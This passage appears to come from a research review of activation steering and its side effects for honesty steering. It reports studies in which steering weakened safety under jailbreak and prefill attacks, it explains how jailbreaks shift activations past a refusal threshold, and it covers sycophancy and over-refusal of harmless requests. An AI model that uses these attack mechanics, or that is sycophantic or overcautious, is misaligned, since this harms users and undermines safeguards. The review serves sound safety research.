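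Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all the methods rely on. Annotators who did not know African-American English often mistook it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words for these groups are overrepresented in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity.

Steering then magnifies the error, because the steered distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x)^β. Suppose two harmless sentences mean the same thing and are equally likely under the base model, but the classifier gives one a 0.95 chance of being non-toxic and the other only 0.60. At β = 1, steering makes the second sentence 0.63 times as likely as the first. At β = 5 the ratio is 0.10, and at β = 10 it is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels both sentences correctly, so measuring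 its accuracy would not reveal this hundredfold difference.

The same errors can distort the evaluation. According to Perspective API, the model that Welbl and colleagues detoxified with their strictest data filter still produced toxic text more often after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-aligned English (22% against 14%), but human raters found no such gap.

A lie detector that relies on wording would do similar damage to honest replies that sound like lies, such as "I don't know". A more fluent base model would not help, because the bias is in the detector.

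### Side effects of steering vectors

A steering vector needs no classifier, but it does need examples with and without the attribute, and it picks up whatever else differs between them. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured the side effects on 17 datasets. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or make the models comply with harmful requests. For each intervention, they summarised the changes in behaviour that it was not supposed to affect:

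entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

The average covers all datasets outside the target category. Squaring counts improvements and losses alike and gives large changes more weight. Even so, if one score out of 16 falls by 40 points and the others stay the same, the entanglement is only 10 points.

Entanglement was highest for social behaviour, such as flattering the user or encouraging needlessly long conversations, and for moral and political judgments. Some social scores worsened by as much as 76%. Reasoning was least affected, with entanglement below 2% in every model, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

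Hallucination is the target closest to honesty, and steering against it had some of the strangest effects. When Siu and colleagues tried to stop models from contradicting the text in their prompts, the models also changed in ways that a test of factual accuracy would not detect. Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. In one version of the experiment, Llama also became more explicitly biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

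The researchers did not score coherence, and they generated at most 64 tokens per answer, so they could not see damage that builds up over a long reply. Broken text is still unlikely to explain the worst social scores, because these scores count replies that do not flatter the user or show another unwanted behaviour, and gibberish would usually count as one. For the same reason, some of the apparent improvements deserve more suspicion.

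### Safe until someone attacks

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé sort the side effects of steering by three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviour closely related to the target, and robustness specificity means it keeps that related behaviour under attack.

Their 2026 case study concerns over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones, including those placed inside a jailbreak prompt. The table shows the scores, in percent, before and after adding a vector computed by subtracting averages. The researchers had included refusals of harmful requests among the positive examples so that the steered model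 would keep refusing them.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe on harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

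Steering worked in all four models and caused no statistically significant change in general knowledge. It also mostly preserved safety on plain harmful requests, but it lowered safety under jailbreaks by 15 to 28 points. Four other steering methods, including one designed to separate false refusals from justified ones, also lowered safety under jailbreaks in every model.

Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. A jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request's activations closer to those of harmless requests. Suppose the model refuses whenever an activation's position along some direction is below 0. A plain harmful request is at −3 and a jailbroken one is at −0.5. A steering vector that adds 1 moves them to −2 and 0.5, so the model still refuses the first but now answers the second.

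An honesty vector could fail the same way. A steered model might keep a user's password secret when a stranger simply asks for it, but reveal it when the stranger claims that withholding it would be dishonest. A test with only plain requests would miss this.

### Fluent text with invented facts

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, studied the effects of increasing steering strength. They steered 13 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of their summaries of chats, news articles or scientific papers.

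Quality fell above a steering strength of about 2. The models first invented facts that fitted the attribute. For example, steering toward positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the attribute, as GPT-2 repeated "experiment" under PPLM. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality fell, and steering sentiment caused more inventions than steering readability.

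The first stage is more dangerous because the summary still reads well. The equivalent for honesty would be a false confession. Steering vectors often come from examples in which the honest model admits a failure, so strong steering might make a model admit failures that never happened. A judge who only checks whether the model disclosed a real failure would miss false confessions, so the test set should include scenarios in which nothing went wrong.

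### What perplexity measures

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures capture fluency. They used prompting, light fine-tuning and three kinds of steering to make four models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots. They tested each model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones.

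Across the combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. A fine-tuned model asked to describe a sound, with socks as the concept, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This is fluent, but its perplexity is high because the wording is surprising.

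The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Two repetitions of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.3, while the sock sentence has 12 out of 13, or 0.92. PPLM's repetition filter already used much the same idea in 2019. The ratio worked because the damage in these experiments was mostly repetition, but it cannot detect an invented fact.

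A method can also score well on fluency by having no effect. When Macocco and colleagues steered models without instruction tuning, the concept appeared but fluency fell sharply. In the instruction-tuned versions, fluency stayed near the maximum and the text was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. So steering toward an unrelated concept can fail on instruction-tuned models, although honesty vectors have had large effects on such models. Steering worked better for removing toxicity, where it beat both prompting and fine-tuning. Suppressing deception may be more like removing toxicity than inserting an unrelated concept such as carrots.

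### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried to repair the damage with a method called KL-then-steer. Before using a steering vector, they train the model so that vectors have little effect on harmless requests. The training minimises

average over v of KL( p_v(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

where x is a harmless prompt, p_v is the model in training with a random steering vector v added, and p is the original model without steering. One training step in eight uses no vector, which helps to preserve the model's unsteered behaviour. The whole process took about 12 hours on one GPU for Llama-2-7B-chat.

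This could in principle teach the model to ignore steering altogether, but steering still affects its responses to jailbreak prompts because they look so different from the training prompts.

The researchers then steered the model toward refusing harmful requests. They measured the success of ordinary jailbreak prompts and of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. MT-Bench scores general helpfulness out of 10. In the last two rows, the researchers steered the model only if a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the prompt.

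| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-trained | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-trained | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Original, flagged prompts only | 0.5 | 20.0% | n/a | 6.53 |
| KL-trained, flagged prompts only | 0.5 | 19.2% | n/a | 6.63 |

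At a strength of 0.5, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points. The KL-trained model, when steered, scored only 0.10 points below the unsteered original, so the training recovered about 80% of the loss. At a strength of 0.75, the training recovered only 27% of a 1.86-point loss, leaving the model 1.36 points below the unsteered original.

Steering only flagged prompts eliminated the loss of helpfulness, but also more than half of the small safety gain. In the original model, steering every prompt reduced the jailbreak success rate by 1.0 percentage point, while steering only flagged prompts reduced it by 0.3. In the KL-trained model, the reductions were 2.7 and 1.2 points. Llama Guard 2 failed to flag about 30% of the prompts in the safety test.

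Ordinary fine-tuning on refusal examples protected against jailbreaks better than any of these combinations. It reduced the jailbreak success rate to 14.3% and kept the MT-Bench score at 6.43 without steering.

Stickland and colleagues also tested sycophancy, which is closer to dishonesty. The user suggests a randomly chosen answer to a multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA, and a sycophantic model accepts it too often.

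| Model | Picks the suggested answer | Picks the correct answer | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| Original, system prompt against sycophancy | 56% | 34% | 6.45 |
| Original, steered at 1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| KL-trained, steered at 1 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| Original, system prompt and steered at 1.5 | 9% | 23% | 6.10 |

Under the same steering, the KL-trained model was less sycophantic, more accurate and slightly more helpful than the original, although nobody had trained it for sycophancy.

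The model in the last row had probably learned to avoid the suggested answer. A random suggestion is sometimes right, and with five options, a model that ignored it would still choose it about 20% of the time. This model chose it only 9% of the time. It would rank best on the sycophancy score alone, but it gave fewer correct answers than the model with no intervention.

### Steering only when needed

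Siu and colleagues tested two other ways to limit side effects. By default, they discarded any steering direction that changed the next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Without this check, steering was at least as effective at reducing hallucination and at increasing harmful compliance, but entanglement often more than doubled. The check can also rule out steering completely, as it did for one method in Gemma, where every direction toward harmful compliance failed it.

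The alternative was to drop the check and steer only when the prompt's activations resembled those of the target task. For harmful compliance, this was as effective as steering every prompt without the check, and entanglement fell almost to the level measured with the check. It worked badly for bias, probably because questions that reveal bias look much like ordinary instructions and triggered the steering too often. Questions that tempt a model to lie may look ordinary too, since a customer can ask whether a product is safe in the same words whether or not the seller has something to hide.

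Braun and colleagues decided whether to steer at each token, as in gated honesty steering. They skipped tokens whose activations already had more of the attribute than the average positive example. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this reduced the damage but usually weakened control. With sentiment steering, chat summaries improved with no loss of control, but the intended shift in news summaries shrank by 0.12 points on average.

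### What to test honesty steering for

These results suggest testing honesty vectors on cases where saying more, or speaking more bluntly, would be wrong. Five kinds of case seem most important, and researchers have measured some much better than others.

A model can honestly keep a customer's address confidential by saying "I can't share that", but "I have no record of that customer" would be a lie. Herbster and colleagues' judge scored how fully a reply disclosed the truth, so it would give a high score to a reply that leaked the address. Lim and colleagues came close to measuring the risk of leaks when they made Qwen3-4B reveal its secret words. A better test would count leaks and false denials separately.

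**Role-play.** A steered model should still be able to write a lying character or bluff in a game. Existing results are discouraging for both steered impostors in Among Us and the weight edit, which also made models resist legitimate requests for false statements.

Siu et al. and Goyal and Daumé measured steered models' compliance with harmful requests, but their vectors targeted hallucination, bias or over-refusal. Honesty vectors need the same test, with and without jailbreaks, because a vector that encourages disclosure could plausibly make a model more willing to explain something dangerous.

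**Tact.** If a beginner asks for feedback on a poem, an honest model can mention the weak ending without calling the poem worthless. Huan and colleagues steered Llama between white lies and malicious ones, but they had told it to lie, so we can learn little from their results about how kindly a steered model tells the truth. To test this, human raters could compare replies that make the same criticism and judge only the tone.

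**Confidence on uncertain facts.** A model that is 60% sure should neither sound certain nor refuse to answer. The tests of Inference-Time Intervention and ODESteer tracked uninformative answers, but not whether the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. Researchers could measure this by asking the model how confident it is in each answer, as a percentage, and grouping the answers by that percentage. About 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence should be correct, both before and after steering.
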